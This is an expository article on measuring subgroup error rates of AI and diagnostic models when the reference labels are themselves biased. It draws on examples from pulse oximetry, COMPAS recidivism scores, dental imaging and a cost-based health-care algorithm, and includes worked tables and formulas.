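# Evaluating subgroup performance when the reference measurements are themselves biased

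## What a subgroup audit compares

A subgroup audit tests whether an AI system makes more mistakes for some groups of people than for others. The auditor collects cases that already have a recorded answer, compares the system's output with that answer, and calculates the error rate for each group, defined for instance by race, sex or age. The recorded answers can also be wrong, and more often for one group than for another.

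*Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (2022) describes a model that estimates blood oxygen from breathing. Its developers tested the model against a pulse oximeter, which shines light through a fingertip and tends to read too high on dark skin. A correct estimate for a Black patient could therefore count as an error.

### The recorded answer and what it stands for

The construct is what an audit is really about, such as illness, low blood oxygen, or how well somebody will do a job. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), which borrows this idea from the social sciences, gives teacher effectiveness and the risk of reoffending as examples. Nobody can observe these directly, so people infer them from things they can observe, relying on assumptions that may be wrong.

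The reference is whatever the audit treats as the correct answer, such as a device reading, a laboratory result, a diagnosis or a human rating. The gold standard is the most accurate measurement available, which may still contain error. For blood oxygen, it is a laboratory analysis of arterial blood. The usual reference can be much less accurate than the gold standard, as it is in dentistry. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews AI tools that look for inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. It cites a study of 67 teeth from cadavers in which a single X-ray detected 27% of the cases confirmed by tissue sections, and a three-dimensional scan detected 89%. Tissue sections are more accurate than either, but a dentist cannot section a living patient's jaw to check a model.

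*The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues, 2025) explains that a study of a single medical test evaluates how well the test agrees with a reference. This agreement amounts to accuracy only if the reference detects the patient's true state.

A proxy label is a recorded quantity that stands in for the construct. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, list several that developers have used: the cost of care for medical need, re-arrest for reoffending, and a supervisor's review for job performance. A proxy can be a poor measure of the construct even when it is recorded accurately. For example, a hospital's accounts may be correct and still be a poor guide to who is ill.

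A reference is biased if its error differs between groups among people with the same true state. If a disease is more common in one group, a good reference will record it more often there, so unequal rates of diagnosis do not prove bias, and equal rates do not rule it out. The observed gap is the difference in performance between groups that an auditor measures against the reference, and the true gap is the difference the auditor would find against the construct.

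### The performance measures

*TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating diagnostic AI (Fazilati, Rajabi, et al., 2026), uses the example of a screening test for a heart disorder given to 1,000 people, 200 of whom have the disorder.

| | Has the disorder | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the person | 160 | 100 | 260 |
| Test does not flag the person | 40 | 700 | 740 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

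Four of the usual measures come straight from these counts.

| Measure | What it gives | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of true cases that the test catches | 160 / 200 | 80% |
| False negative rate | Share of true cases that the test misses | 40 / 200 | 20% |
| False positive rate | Share of non-cases that the test flags | 100 / 800 | 12.5% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged people who are true cases | 160 / 260 | 61.5% |

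For each group, an auditor makes a table with the test results in rows and the reference results in columns, then compares the groups. Errors in the reference put people in the wrong column, which can change both the numerator and the denominator of sensitivity and the false positive rate. They can change only the numerator of the positive predictive value, because its denominator is the number of people the test flagged.

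Calibration applies to models that output a probability. A model is well calibrated if, among people to whom it gives a 30% risk, about 30% turn out to have the condition. In the example, 61.5% of the flagged people have the disorder, as do 5.4% of the others (40 of 740). A model that gave the flagged people an average risk of 80% would overstate their risk. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) treats calibration as a core measure because errors in it lead to systematic overtreatment or undertreatment. The corresponding condition for comparing groups is sufficiency, which holds when people with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their group. Ferrante and Echeveste (2024), in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, point out that a standard summary of calibration error rises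 as the sample shrinks, so a model can appear poorly calibrated for a group only because the group is small.

The same system can perform equally across groups on one of these measures and unequally on another. Suppose the heart test keeps its sensitivity and false positive rate in a second group where only 50 people in 1,000 have the disorder. It flags 40 true cases and about 119 healthy people, and the positive predictive value drops to 25%.

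This effect was central to a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate for Black defendants than for white ones. Critics replied that the score's predictive value and calibration were similar across races. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) recounts how later papers showed that a tool cannot satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. But the data recorded re-arrests rather than reoffending. If police are more likely to arrest one group for the same offence, part of the difference in rates that produces the conflict comes from the reference measurement.

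### Three kinds of error in a reference

If a laboratory mixes up two blood samples in every hundred, whoever the blood came from, random error is equal in all groups. The reference is noisy but not biased in the sense used here, though the noise can still distort a comparison when the condition is more common in one group.

Random error can also be larger in one group. That group's readings still centre on the true values but scatter more widely, so more of them fall on the wrong side of any cut-off.

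Systematic error in one direction for one group is different because the mistakes do not cancel out. For example, doctors may miss a disease more often in women than in men but seldom diagnose it in anyone who doesn't have it. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) imitates this pattern in medical image collections by changing the label of a random 25% of one group's true cases to "negative". Fogliato and colleagues use the same pattern in their analysis of re-arrest, assuming that the police never catch some people who reoffend but make no false arrests.

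A real instrument can have both a group-specific offset and a group-specific scatter. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* uses hospital figures in which oximeters read too high by an average of 1.16 percentage points for Black patients and 0.44 for white patients, with a scatter of 4.48 and 3.80 points respectively. It calculates that when the oximeter reads 94%, the true value is below 88% for about 14% of Black patients and 7% of white patients. Replacing only the white patients' offset with the larger one raises the 7% to about 10%, and replacing only their scatter raises it to about 11%. Correcting the average reading would therefore leave much of the difference between the groups in place.

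In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) follow the usual statistical practice of using "bias" for systematic error and "precision" for random error. The definition of a biased reference given above is broader and includes either kind of error.

### Where bias enters

An oximeter estimates blood oxygen by passing two wavelengths of light through the finger and measuring how much the blood absorbs. Skin pigment interferes with the signal strongly enough that the data contain information about the patient's group. *Bias in vital signs?* trained models to guess patients' ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.72 with the fingertip oxygen reading and 0.60 with oxygen measured through an arterial line.

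Most reference values are calculated from raw readings with a formula. Laboratories estimate kidney function by putting a blood result into an equation, and some of the kidney and lung equations have included the patient's race. A simple cut-off is also a formula, and it can magnify a small disagreement between devices. In *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures*, Tekwe, Oladuti and colleagues (2026) studied 45 people who wore two brands of glucose monitor at once. Clinicians treat spending more than 4% of the time below 70 mg/dL as a sign of too much low blood sugar. Seventeen of the 45 people exceeded that limit according to one monitor, and none did according to the other. This is not a comparison of demographic groups, but the cut-off would have the same effect on a sensor offset that affected only one group.

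The outcomes a subgroup audit can compare depend on who was tested. Courts can record whether a defendant was re-arrested on bail only if a judge released that defendant, and some child-welfare outcomes exist only for families whom officials chose to investigate. Guerdan and colleagues call this selective labels. A data set may also record an untested patient as healthy. Kulkarni and Visweswaran (2026), in *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, make a similar point that when hospital admission is used to measure illness, people who struggle to get care can appear to be at lower risk. Restricting the audit to people with known outcomes does not solve the problem. According to *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), a decision rule tuned to shrink the gap between groups among accepted people can hide the gap in the whole population, and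 filling in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions can amplify the bias.

A label depends on the person or program that assigns it. Clinicians' judgements differ. Alkhattab and Bokhary report that two specialists who independently read 1,717 dental X-rays disagreed on 22% of teeth. *False Confidence* (2026) examines a collection of neck scans in which experts outlined some images and a program trained on their outlines did the rest. A new model trained on the same expert outlines produced outlines closer to the program's than to the experts'. Scoring the model against the program's outlines inflated its result by about 8 points on a 100-point measure of overlap, and could reverse the conclusion about whether the model was fair.

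Measurement error can lead to missing data. A patient whose oximeter reading is falsely reassuring may never have the arterial blood test that would have exposed the error, so the case is missing from the data an auditor would want.

### Why the audit's own numbers cannot reveal the problem

In the heart test example, 50 of the 800 people whom the reference records as healthy might have the disorder. If the test flagged all 50, its true sensitivity is 210 out of 250, or 84%. If it flagged none of them, its true sensitivity is 160 out of 250, or 64%. The auditor sees the same four counts (160, 40, 100 and 700) in both cases, and would also see them if the reference had made no mistakes. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the share of people in each cell, but it would not help the auditor choose between these explanations. Fogliato and colleagues also treat the true table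 as differing from the observed one by unknown numbers of hidden cases, and they note that the observed data alone generally cannot rule out even the extreme possibilities.

Models often learn from the same kind of label that auditors later use to test them. A model trained on diagnoses that miss many sick women can learn to miss them too, and the audit then counts each shared error as a correct answer. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes how a classifier appears to pass a fairness test because the test has the same bias as the training labels. How much a model learns the errors in a group's labels depends partly on whether it can tell the groups apart. In the experiment with 25% altered labels, tests on clean data found no significant loss of accuracy when the images gave little clue to the patient's group, but when the group was easy to recognise, accuracy fell mainly for the underdiagnosed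 group.

The same limit applies to the breathing model. The oximeter gave Black subjects higher average oxygen readings than white subjects, while the model's average estimates for the two groups were closer together. Its developers concluded that the model corrects or reduces the sensor's bias. They are probably right, given what other studies have found about oximeters, but these averages alone cannot show whether the model or the oximeter is closer to the true oxygen levels.

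Some methods look for bad labels without a better reference by training a second model and finding places where its confident predictions differ from the annotations. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), researchers eroded the outlines for one group in a set of face images. The estimated error rate for that group rose from 3.1% to 9.3% and then 15.0% as the erosion increased, while the other group's rate stayed near 3%. The method uses the images as well as the audit's counts, and it weakens when the second model learns the systematic error itself, so its results are a reason to investigate but do not measure the error. To go further, an auditor needs a better measurement for at least some of the patients, a later outcome that does not depend on the reference, or an explicit assumption about how the reference errs. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that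 papers in this field often acknowledge that their labels may be biased but rarely measure by how much.

### How auditors know who is in which group

Age and sex usually come from records. Race and ethnicity come from self-reports or a clerk's entry. Researchers who study skin tone can judge it against a colour chart or measure it with a light meter, but they often use race instead, which makes the group label a proxy too.

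Group labels can be missing or wrong. In the study by Martin and colleagues, 737 of the 903 intensive-care patients had an ethnic group on record, while the researchers measured skin tone directly for everyone. Kulkarni and Visweswaran warn that health records may list a patient's race incorrectly or not at all. According to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), the way group labels are observed or lost affects both the disparities an audit reports and the remedy it recommends. Some auditors fill the gaps with a second model that guesses each person's group. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) proves that the resulting error in the measured disparity grows with the guessing model's error rate and with the size of the true disparity, so guessed groups are least reliable when the audited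 system is most unfair.

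## How a biased reference changes the measured gap

A reference that misses more cases in one group can make an unfair model look fair, or a fair model look unfair. The effect depends on the model's predictions for the cases the reference misses. The two invented examples below both have two groups of 1,000 patients, with 100 true cases in each group. The reference finds every case in group A but only 60 of the 100 in group B, and records the other 40, the hidden cases, as healthy. It never records a healthy person as ill.

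### A gap that the reference hides

Suppose the illness often causes unusual symptoms in group B, and neither the doctors who made the diagnoses nor the model recognise them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 100 |
| Cases the reference records | 100 | 60 |
| Recorded cases the model flags | 95 | 57 |
| Hidden cases | 0 | 40 |
| Hidden cases the model flags | – | 8 |
| Observed sensitivity | 95 / 100 = 95% | 57 / 60 = 95% |
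| True sensitivity | 95 / 100 = 95% | 65 / 100 = 65% |

The auditor reports equal sensitivity, but the model misses 5% of the sick people in group A and 35% of those in group B.

The other measures don't help much. If the model also flags 90 of the 900 healthy people in each group, the observed false positive rate is 10% in group A and 10.4% in group B (98 of 940). The positive predictive value differs much more, at 51% in group A and 37% in group B, but the auditor can attribute this to prevalence. The reference records the illness in 10% of group A and 6% of group B, and predictive value drops when a condition is rarer. The counts would look the same if group B really had 60 cases and the model worked almost exactly as well there as in group A.

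### A gap that the reference invents

Now suppose the model has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. The reference again misses 40 cases in group B, but this time at random, perhaps because a clinic lost some records. The model flags 36 of the 40, the same 90% as among all other cases.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People the model flags | 180 | 180 |
| Flagged people recorded as cases | 90 | 54 |
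| People recorded as healthy | 900 | 940 |
| Flagged people recorded as healthy | 90 | 126 |
| Observed sensitivity | 90 / 100 = 90% | 54 / 60 = 90% |
| Observed positive predictive value | 90 / 180 = 50% | 54 / 180 = 30% |
| Observed false positive rate | 90 / 900 = 10% | 126 / 940 = 13.4% |

In group B, 36 of the model's apparent false alarms are sick people whom the reference missed. The auditor would count them as errors and conclude that the model raises too many false alarms in that group. A developer who responded by raising the threshold for group B would make the model miss more sick people.

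An auditor who compares only sensitivity reaches the right conclusion in this example but the wrong one in the previous example, so choosing a different measure does not protect against a biased reference.

### What decides the direction

Fogliato and colleagues proved in which direction each measure can be wrong when the reference misses cases but makes no other errors. The observed positive predictive value can be too low but never too high, because any hidden case that the model flags counts as a false alarm. The observed false negative and false positive rates can each be too low or too high. The false negative rate is too low if the model misses hidden cases more often than recorded ones, as it does in the hidden-gap example (80% against 5%). The false positive rate is too high if the model flags a larger share of the hidden cases than of everybody recorded as healthy.

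Fogliato and colleagues applied these rules to COMPAS, the reoffending score described earlier, in response to the common defence that its error-rate gaps merely reflect a higher rate of re-arrest among Black defendants. White defendants had the lower false positive rate (23%) and the higher false negative rate (48%). The analysis supposed that the two groups actually reoffended at the same rate, and that 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being caught. The gap in false positive rates would then be smaller than ProPublica reported only if COMPAS had rated fewer than about 23% of those uncaught people as high risk. The gap in false negative rates would be smaller only if it had rated more than about 52% of them as high risk. The two gaps therefore cannot both be smaller than reported, and if the share rated high risk was between these two figures, both are larger.

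The calculation assumes that the police made no false arrests and caught every Black defendant who reoffended. The researchers call both assumptions implausible and use them to keep the mathematics simple. Even so, the example undermines the idea that equal reoffending rates would make the gaps disappear.

### When the errors are independent

Real references also record illness in some healthy people. This changes the observed sensitivity even if the model's errors are independent of the reference's errors, meaning that among people with the same true state, the model is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the reference is wrong.

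Let *p* be the share of a group that has the condition. Let *S* and *F* be the model's true sensitivity and false positive rate, and *s* and *f* those of the reference, all measured against the construct. Then:

**Observed sensitivity = [*p*·*s*·*S* + (1 − *p*)·*f*·*F*] / [*p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)·*f*]**

The denominator is the share of the group that the reference records as cases, which is the true cases it finds plus the healthy people it labels as ill. The numerator is the part of each that the model flags. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives the same formula using patient counts. He considers the independence assumption reasonable if, for example, the test and the reference work by different mechanisms.

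The formula is a weighted average of the model's sensitivity and its false positive rate. If the reference never labels a healthy person as ill, *f* is zero and the observed sensitivity equals the true one, no matter how many cases the reference misses at random. This is why sensitivity was correct in the invented-gap example. If the reference labels healthy people as ill, the observed sensitivity moves towards the false positive rate. The shift is largest when the condition is rare, because there are then more healthy people to mislabel.

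A biased reference can create a large apparent gap between groups. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, works through 1,000 cases of which 100 are truly positive. The classifier correctly labels 80% of the positives and 80% of the negatives, and the reference correctly labels 90% of each. The reference records 180 positives, half of them false positives. The classifier flags 72 of the 90 true positives and 18 of the 90 false positives, so its observed sensitivity is 90 out of 180, or 50%. If an auditor had a perfect reference for group A and this one for group B, a model with 80% sensitivity in both groups would appear to have a 30-point gap.

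A reference with the same error rates in both groups is not biased under the definition used here, but it can still produce a false gap in sensitivity. If the condition affects 300 people in 1,000 in one group and 100 in 1,000 in the other, the formula gives observed sensitivities of 68% and 50%, even though the model and the reference are the same.

The positive predictive value has a similar formula. If *V* is the true value, the observed value is *V*·*s* + (1 − *V*)·*f*. In the invented-gap example, *V* is 50%, *s* is 60% and *f* is zero, which gives the observed 30%. In Foody's example, the true value is 31% and the observed value is 35%, so an imperfect reference can also make alarms look slightly more reliable than they are.

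Random errors can also affect groups differently because one group is small. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics* (2023), Adebayo, Hall and colleagues kept trained models fixed, flipped up to 30% of the test labels at random, and recalculated calibration error for the largest and smallest demographic groups. Across six tasks, calibration error changed by a larger percentage in the smallest group. In an income-prediction task, flipping 10% of the labels changed calibration error by at least 20%. Real labelling mistakes are seldom this random, and the experiment treats the original labels as correct, so it is probably the simplest version of the problem.

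### When the model and the reference share errors

Foody repeats the calculation with the same classifier and the same number of reference errors, but now the classifier makes every mistake that the reference makes. It also calls positive the 90 negatives that the reference calls positive, and it also misses the 10 positives that the reference misses. The observed sensitivity is now 170 out of 180, or 94%, while the true sensitivity is still 80%.

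| | True value | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% | 94% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 21% | 11% |
| Positive predictive value | 31% | 35% | 65% |

Shared errors can even make a useless classifier look good. Foody tested a classifier no better than tossing a coin against a reference that mislabeled 30% of cases, all of which the classifier also got wrong. On a correlation measure where coin-tossing should score 0 and a perfect classifier 1, the classifier scored up to 0.65.

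Errors that overlap only partly can still inflate a new test's measured sensitivity. Doctors usually confirm typhoid fever by growing the bacteria from a blood sample, which finds only about half of the cases but almost never gives a false alarm. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives a constructed example of a new test with a true sensitivity of 80%. Measured against blood culture, its sensitivity is 80% if the two tests' errors are independent and 96% if they are correlated. In the correlated case, the new test catches 96% of the cases that the culture finds and 64% of those it misses. The errors could easily overlap like this if both tests tend to miss patients who have few bacteria in their blood.

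An AI model trained on the same kind of label as the reference is especially likely to share the reference's errors, as in the earlier example of a model that learns to miss sick women. Testing on held-out data does not help, because the labellers' systematic mistakes are in both the training and test data. Truly random mistakes do not carry over to new patients, because they have no pattern for the model to learn.

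Using the same source of information for the model and the reference has a similar effect, even if the model never saw the reference labels. Alkhattab and Bokhary distinguish this from the better-known problem of incorporation bias, in which the test result helps to determine the reference. Hiding the model's output from the people who label the images prevents incorporation bias, but if an X-ray doesn't show a lesion, the dentist and the model will still both miss it. In 34 of the 44 dental AI studies they examined, the reference was a reading of the same image that the model received, or they could not establish what the reference was. One commercial product had a sensitivity of 92.3% against readers of the same X-rays and 47.9% against three-dimensional scans read separately. The two evaluations used different patients and designs, so the reference explains only some of that difference,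 and how much is unknown.

Alkhattab and Bokhary also calculate what a model's true sensitivity would be if it simply imitated its labellers. It would equal the reported sensitivity times the share of cases that the labellers catch, plus a small contribution from cases they miss but the model flags by accident. Suppose the labellers catch 90% of cases in group A and 60% in group B, and the model has a reported sensitivity of 90% and a reported false positive rate of 2% in both. Its true sensitivity would be about 81% in group A and 55% in group B, a gap that the reported figures hide.

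A model may also do better than its labellers, for instance by using image details that people overlook. Its observed sensitivity is usually too low if its errors are independent of the labellers' errors, and too high if it imitates them. Data scored only against the labellers cannot show which of these applies. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) found in simulations that the usual correction formulas, which are designed for independent errors, failed when errors were correlated, as they are when a model imitates its labellers.

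### When a model passes a fairness test on a proxy

Many audits compare scores instead of yes-or-no flags and test for sufficiency. When the outcome is a proxy label, the auditor needs to know whether passing the test on the proxy means passing it on the construct. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) describes the conditions under which it does.

They start with a model that predicts a biased proxy as well as possible. Suppose again that the reference records all cases in group A and a random 60% of cases in group B. Take one patient from each group, both with a 50% chance of being ill. If the model knows each patient's group, it will give the group A patient a score of 50% and the group B patient 30%. Both scores match the recorded outcomes, so the model passes a check against the reference. But if a hospital treats everyone who scores above 40%, it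 treats the patient from group A and turns away the equally sick patient from group B. A score of 40% corresponds to a 40% chance of real illness in group A and about 67% in group B. Mhasawade and colleagues use this effect to define bias. They call a proxy biased if even the best possible model of it, fitted to each group, violates sufficiency on the construct.

Improving a model's fit to biased labels can make it less fair. For example, if a developer notices that scores don't match recorded outcomes in group B and adds group membership as an input to fix this, the model learns the bias in the labels.

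#### The causal diagrams

To work out what an auditor can infer, Mhasawade and colleagues draw diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Some proxies are effects of the construct. Illness leads to health-care spending, for example:

patient's group → illness → spending

In this diagram, group is related to spending only through illness, so spending is an unbiased proxy. If people in one group find it harder to get care, the diagram gains a second route from group to spending that bypasses illness, and spending becomes a biased proxy.

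Other proxies are causes of the construct. For example, high blood pressure might stand in for a later stroke. This proxy is unbiased if group membership is related to stroke only through blood pressure, but not if something else also makes strokes more common in one group.

| Kind of proxy | Model passes on the proxy | Model fails on the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the construct, unbiased | Passes on the construct, under extra assumptions | Fails on the construct |
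| Effect of the construct, biased | Fails on the construct, under extra assumptions | Settles nothing |
| Cause of the construct, unbiased | Passes on the construct | Fails on the construct, under extra assumptions |
| Cause of the construct, biased | Fails on the construct, under extra assumptions | Settles nothing |

When spending is an unbiased effect of illness, groups with the same score and the same rate of illness must have the same rate of high spending. So if two groups with the same score differ in spending, they must also differ in illness. Finding no difference in spending is weaker evidence, because noise in the proxy can hide a real difference in illness. If the proxy identifies 60% of cases in both groups and never labels a healthy person as ill, true illness rates of 50% and 30% at the same score appear as 30% and 18%. With a weaker proxy, the gap may be too small to detect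 in a sample of typical size.

Suppose instead that the proxy is a cause of the outcome, as blood pressure is of stroke. If blood pressure is the only link between group and stroke, and people with the same score have the same blood pressure in both groups, they must also have the same rate of stroke. But if blood pressure has little effect on strokes, a difference in blood pressure between the groups may lead to almost no difference in strokes.

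The extra assumptions in the biased rows rule out coincidences in which something else cancels the bias in the proxy. Mhasawade and colleagues leave a full statement of these assumptions to future work. If the assumptions hold, passing the test on a biased proxy is evidence that the model is unfair.

#### The simulation

They checked this reasoning with simulated data, where the true label is available. For each scenario they generated 10,000 people in two groups of about equal size, used half for training and half for testing, and trained a separate model on each label. Every model included each person's group as an input.

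In one scenario, three proxies are effects of the true label. The equations make one unbiased proxy positive for roughly 72% of true cases and 50% of other people. A second unbiased proxy is noisier and is positive only a few percentage points more often for true cases than for others. The biased proxy is positive for about 82% of true cases and 50% of other people in one group, and for about 98% and 90% in the other.

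The model trained on the biased proxy passed on that proxy but failed on the true label and on both unbiased proxies, although the failure was harder to see on the noisy one. The model trained on the true label passed on both unbiased proxies but failed on the biased one. An auditor who had only the biased proxy would therefore have rejected the fair model and approved the unfair one. The same thing happened when the biased proxy was a cause of the true label. When all the available proxies were biased, training on any of them produced a model that failed on the true label.

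The bias in these simulations is very strong, so they confirm the direction of the effect but not its size in practice. Mhasawade and colleagues ran a test on more realistic data, a synthetic insurance data set of 48,784 patient-years that Obermeyer and colleagues had released with a study of a programme for patients who need extra care. They trained a model to predict medical spending and treated the number of chronic conditions as an unbiased proxy for health. When the model did not use race as an input, white patients had higher spending than Black patients with the same score, while Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race made spending roughly equal at the same score but widened the gap in chronic conditions.

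The method's weakness is that the auditor needs at least one unbiased proxy to expose a biased one, and has to use subject knowledge to tell them apart because the data alone are not enough. Mhasawade and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can identify a biased proxy when no unbiased one exists.

### The direction of each distortion

The table below shows the direction in which each kind of reference error moves the observed figures for the affected group. It assumes that the model flags true cases at a higher rate than healthy people. The recorded rate of illness at a given score generally moves in the same direction as the positive predictive value, so a reference that misses cases makes a well-calibrated model seem to overestimate risk.

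| Error in the reference | Observed sensitivity | Observed false positive rate | Observed positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses cases at random | Correct | Too high | Too low |
| Misses mainly cases that the model also misses | Too high | Slightly too high or too low | Too low, or correct if the model flags none of the hidden cases |
| Misses mainly cases that the model catches | Too low | Too high | Too low |
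| Labels healthy people as ill at random | Too low, especially if the condition is rare | Correct | Too high |
| Labels healthy people as ill when the model also flags them | Too high | Too low | Too high |
| Makes both kinds of mistake at random | Too low | Too high | Too high or too low |
| Makes both kinds of mistake, and the model repeats them | Too high | Too low | Too high |

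## Deciding what the label is meant to stand for

The auditor first decides what the system should estimate and writes down this construct. The auditor then lists the recorded quantities that could stand for it and notes how each one could differ between groups even if the construct did not.

### Writing down the construct

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organisations that use health-care algorithms, separates the ideal target, which is what the algorithm should predict, from the actual target, which is the variable it does predict. In its worked example, an employee of a health system asks the team that uses a "risk engine" what it predicts, and the team answers that it predicts risk. The employee learns only from the developer's promotional materials that it predicts each patient's medical spending over the next year. The team tells the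 employee that it uses the scores to find patients whose health is likely to get worse, so that they can have extra help, and the construct is therefore future health need.

The playbook distinguishes algorithms that aim at the right quantity but measure it badly for some groups, as pulse oximeters do, from algorithms that aim at the wrong quantity. Its developers say that, in their experience, wrong targets are far more common. Ordinary accuracy checks do not detect a wrong target, because an algorithm can predict the wrong quantity very accurately for everyone.

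For health need, an auditor's list might look like this:

| Recorded quantity | Why it could stand for health need | Why it could differ between equally sick groups |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of care | Sick people use more care | Some people find it harder to get care |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | Reflects crises that earlier care might prevent | People without a regular doctor may use emergency departments more |
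| Number of diagnosed chronic conditions | Counts illnesses directly | A doctor has to see the patient and make the diagnosis |
| Blood pressure and laboratory results | Do not depend on a diagnosis | Exist only for people who had the test |
| Symptoms that patients report | Come from the patient | Stress and other circumstances can affect them |

None of these is free of problems, but they could go wrong for different reasons, so an auditor can check one against another.

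### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The playbook's example comes from a real case. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

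The researchers had the scores, costs and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

Judged by cost, the algorithm looked fair. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores they cost $35,541 and $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

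Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The difference was still $1,144 when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant. They suggest that poverty makes it harder to get care even with insurance, because of transport, work or childcare, and that relations between patients and doctors also matter. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when they were randomly assigned to a Black doctor rather than a white one. Whatever the causes, an algorithm that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

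The researchers used a simulation to estimate how removing the whole gap in chronic conditions would change who gets help. They kept the original scores but replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

In the other calculation, the researchers changed the label. They trained three new algorithms in the same way on two-thirds of the hospital's data, each to predict a different outcome, and tested them on the remaining third.

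| Label used for training | Black patients in the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those who would get help automatically. The three algorithms differed much less on the other measures, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy could have defended any of the labels.

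The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors made many of the final decisions but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health among patients with similar scores would have raised it to 26.9%.

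### Comparing people with equal scores

Other auditors can use the same comparison if they have the scores, each person's group and a second proxy:

1. Choose a second proxy that is probably less biased than the algorithm's label, or at least goes wrong for different reasons.
2. Divide people into narrow bands by score, including a band at each threshold where the score changes a decision.
3. Calculate the average of the second proxy for each group in each band, with a margin of error.
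4. Look for bands in which one group is worse off. People in that group have to be sicker to get the same score, and so the same help.
5. Repeat the comparison with other proxies.

The bands need to be narrow because one group may have more people near the top of a wide band, and its members in that band would then be sicker on average even if the score worked equally well for everyone. Narrow bands need a lot of data. The hospital had about 100,000 patient-years, but only about 530 of the patient-years in the top 3% of scores came from Black patients.

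The auditor also has to consider whether the decision has already changed the outcome. If the programme made its participants healthier, their later health would understate their need for it. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks that ruled out a large effect of this kind.

The most serious weakness is that diagnoses also depend on access to care. A person who seldom sees a doctor will have low costs and few recorded conditions. If doctors had diagnosed 90% of white patients' chronic conditions but only 75% of Black patients', the recorded averages of 3.8 and 4.8 would correspond to true averages of about 4.2 and 6.4, and the true gap would be more than twice the recorded one. So if Black patients are more likely to have undiagnosed illnesses, the study's finding of bias holds, but it underestimates the size of the bias.

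A comparison that finds no gap is much less informative. With the same rates of diagnosis, recorded averages of 3.8 in both groups would correspond to true averages of 4.2 and 5.1. A second proxy can also err in the opposite direction. If people who lack a regular doctor go to emergency departments with problems that others take to a clinic, a comparison based on emergency costs could show a gap that doesn't exist or exaggerate a real one.

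The blood pressure and laboratory results partly answer the objection, because they do not depend on a diagnosis and they showed the same pattern. But laboratory results exist only for patients who were tested. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing*, compared emergency visits by Black and white patients at two teaching hospitals, matching them on age, sex, main complaint and the urgency score that a nurse gave on arrival. At the Boston hospital, 63.0% of white patients and 61.3% of Black patients had a blood count, and 10.3% and 9.5% had a blood culture, which looks for infection. Black patients were more likely to have a troponin test, which detects heart damage (19.3%, compared with 17.2% of white patients). The Michigan hospital had similar differences.

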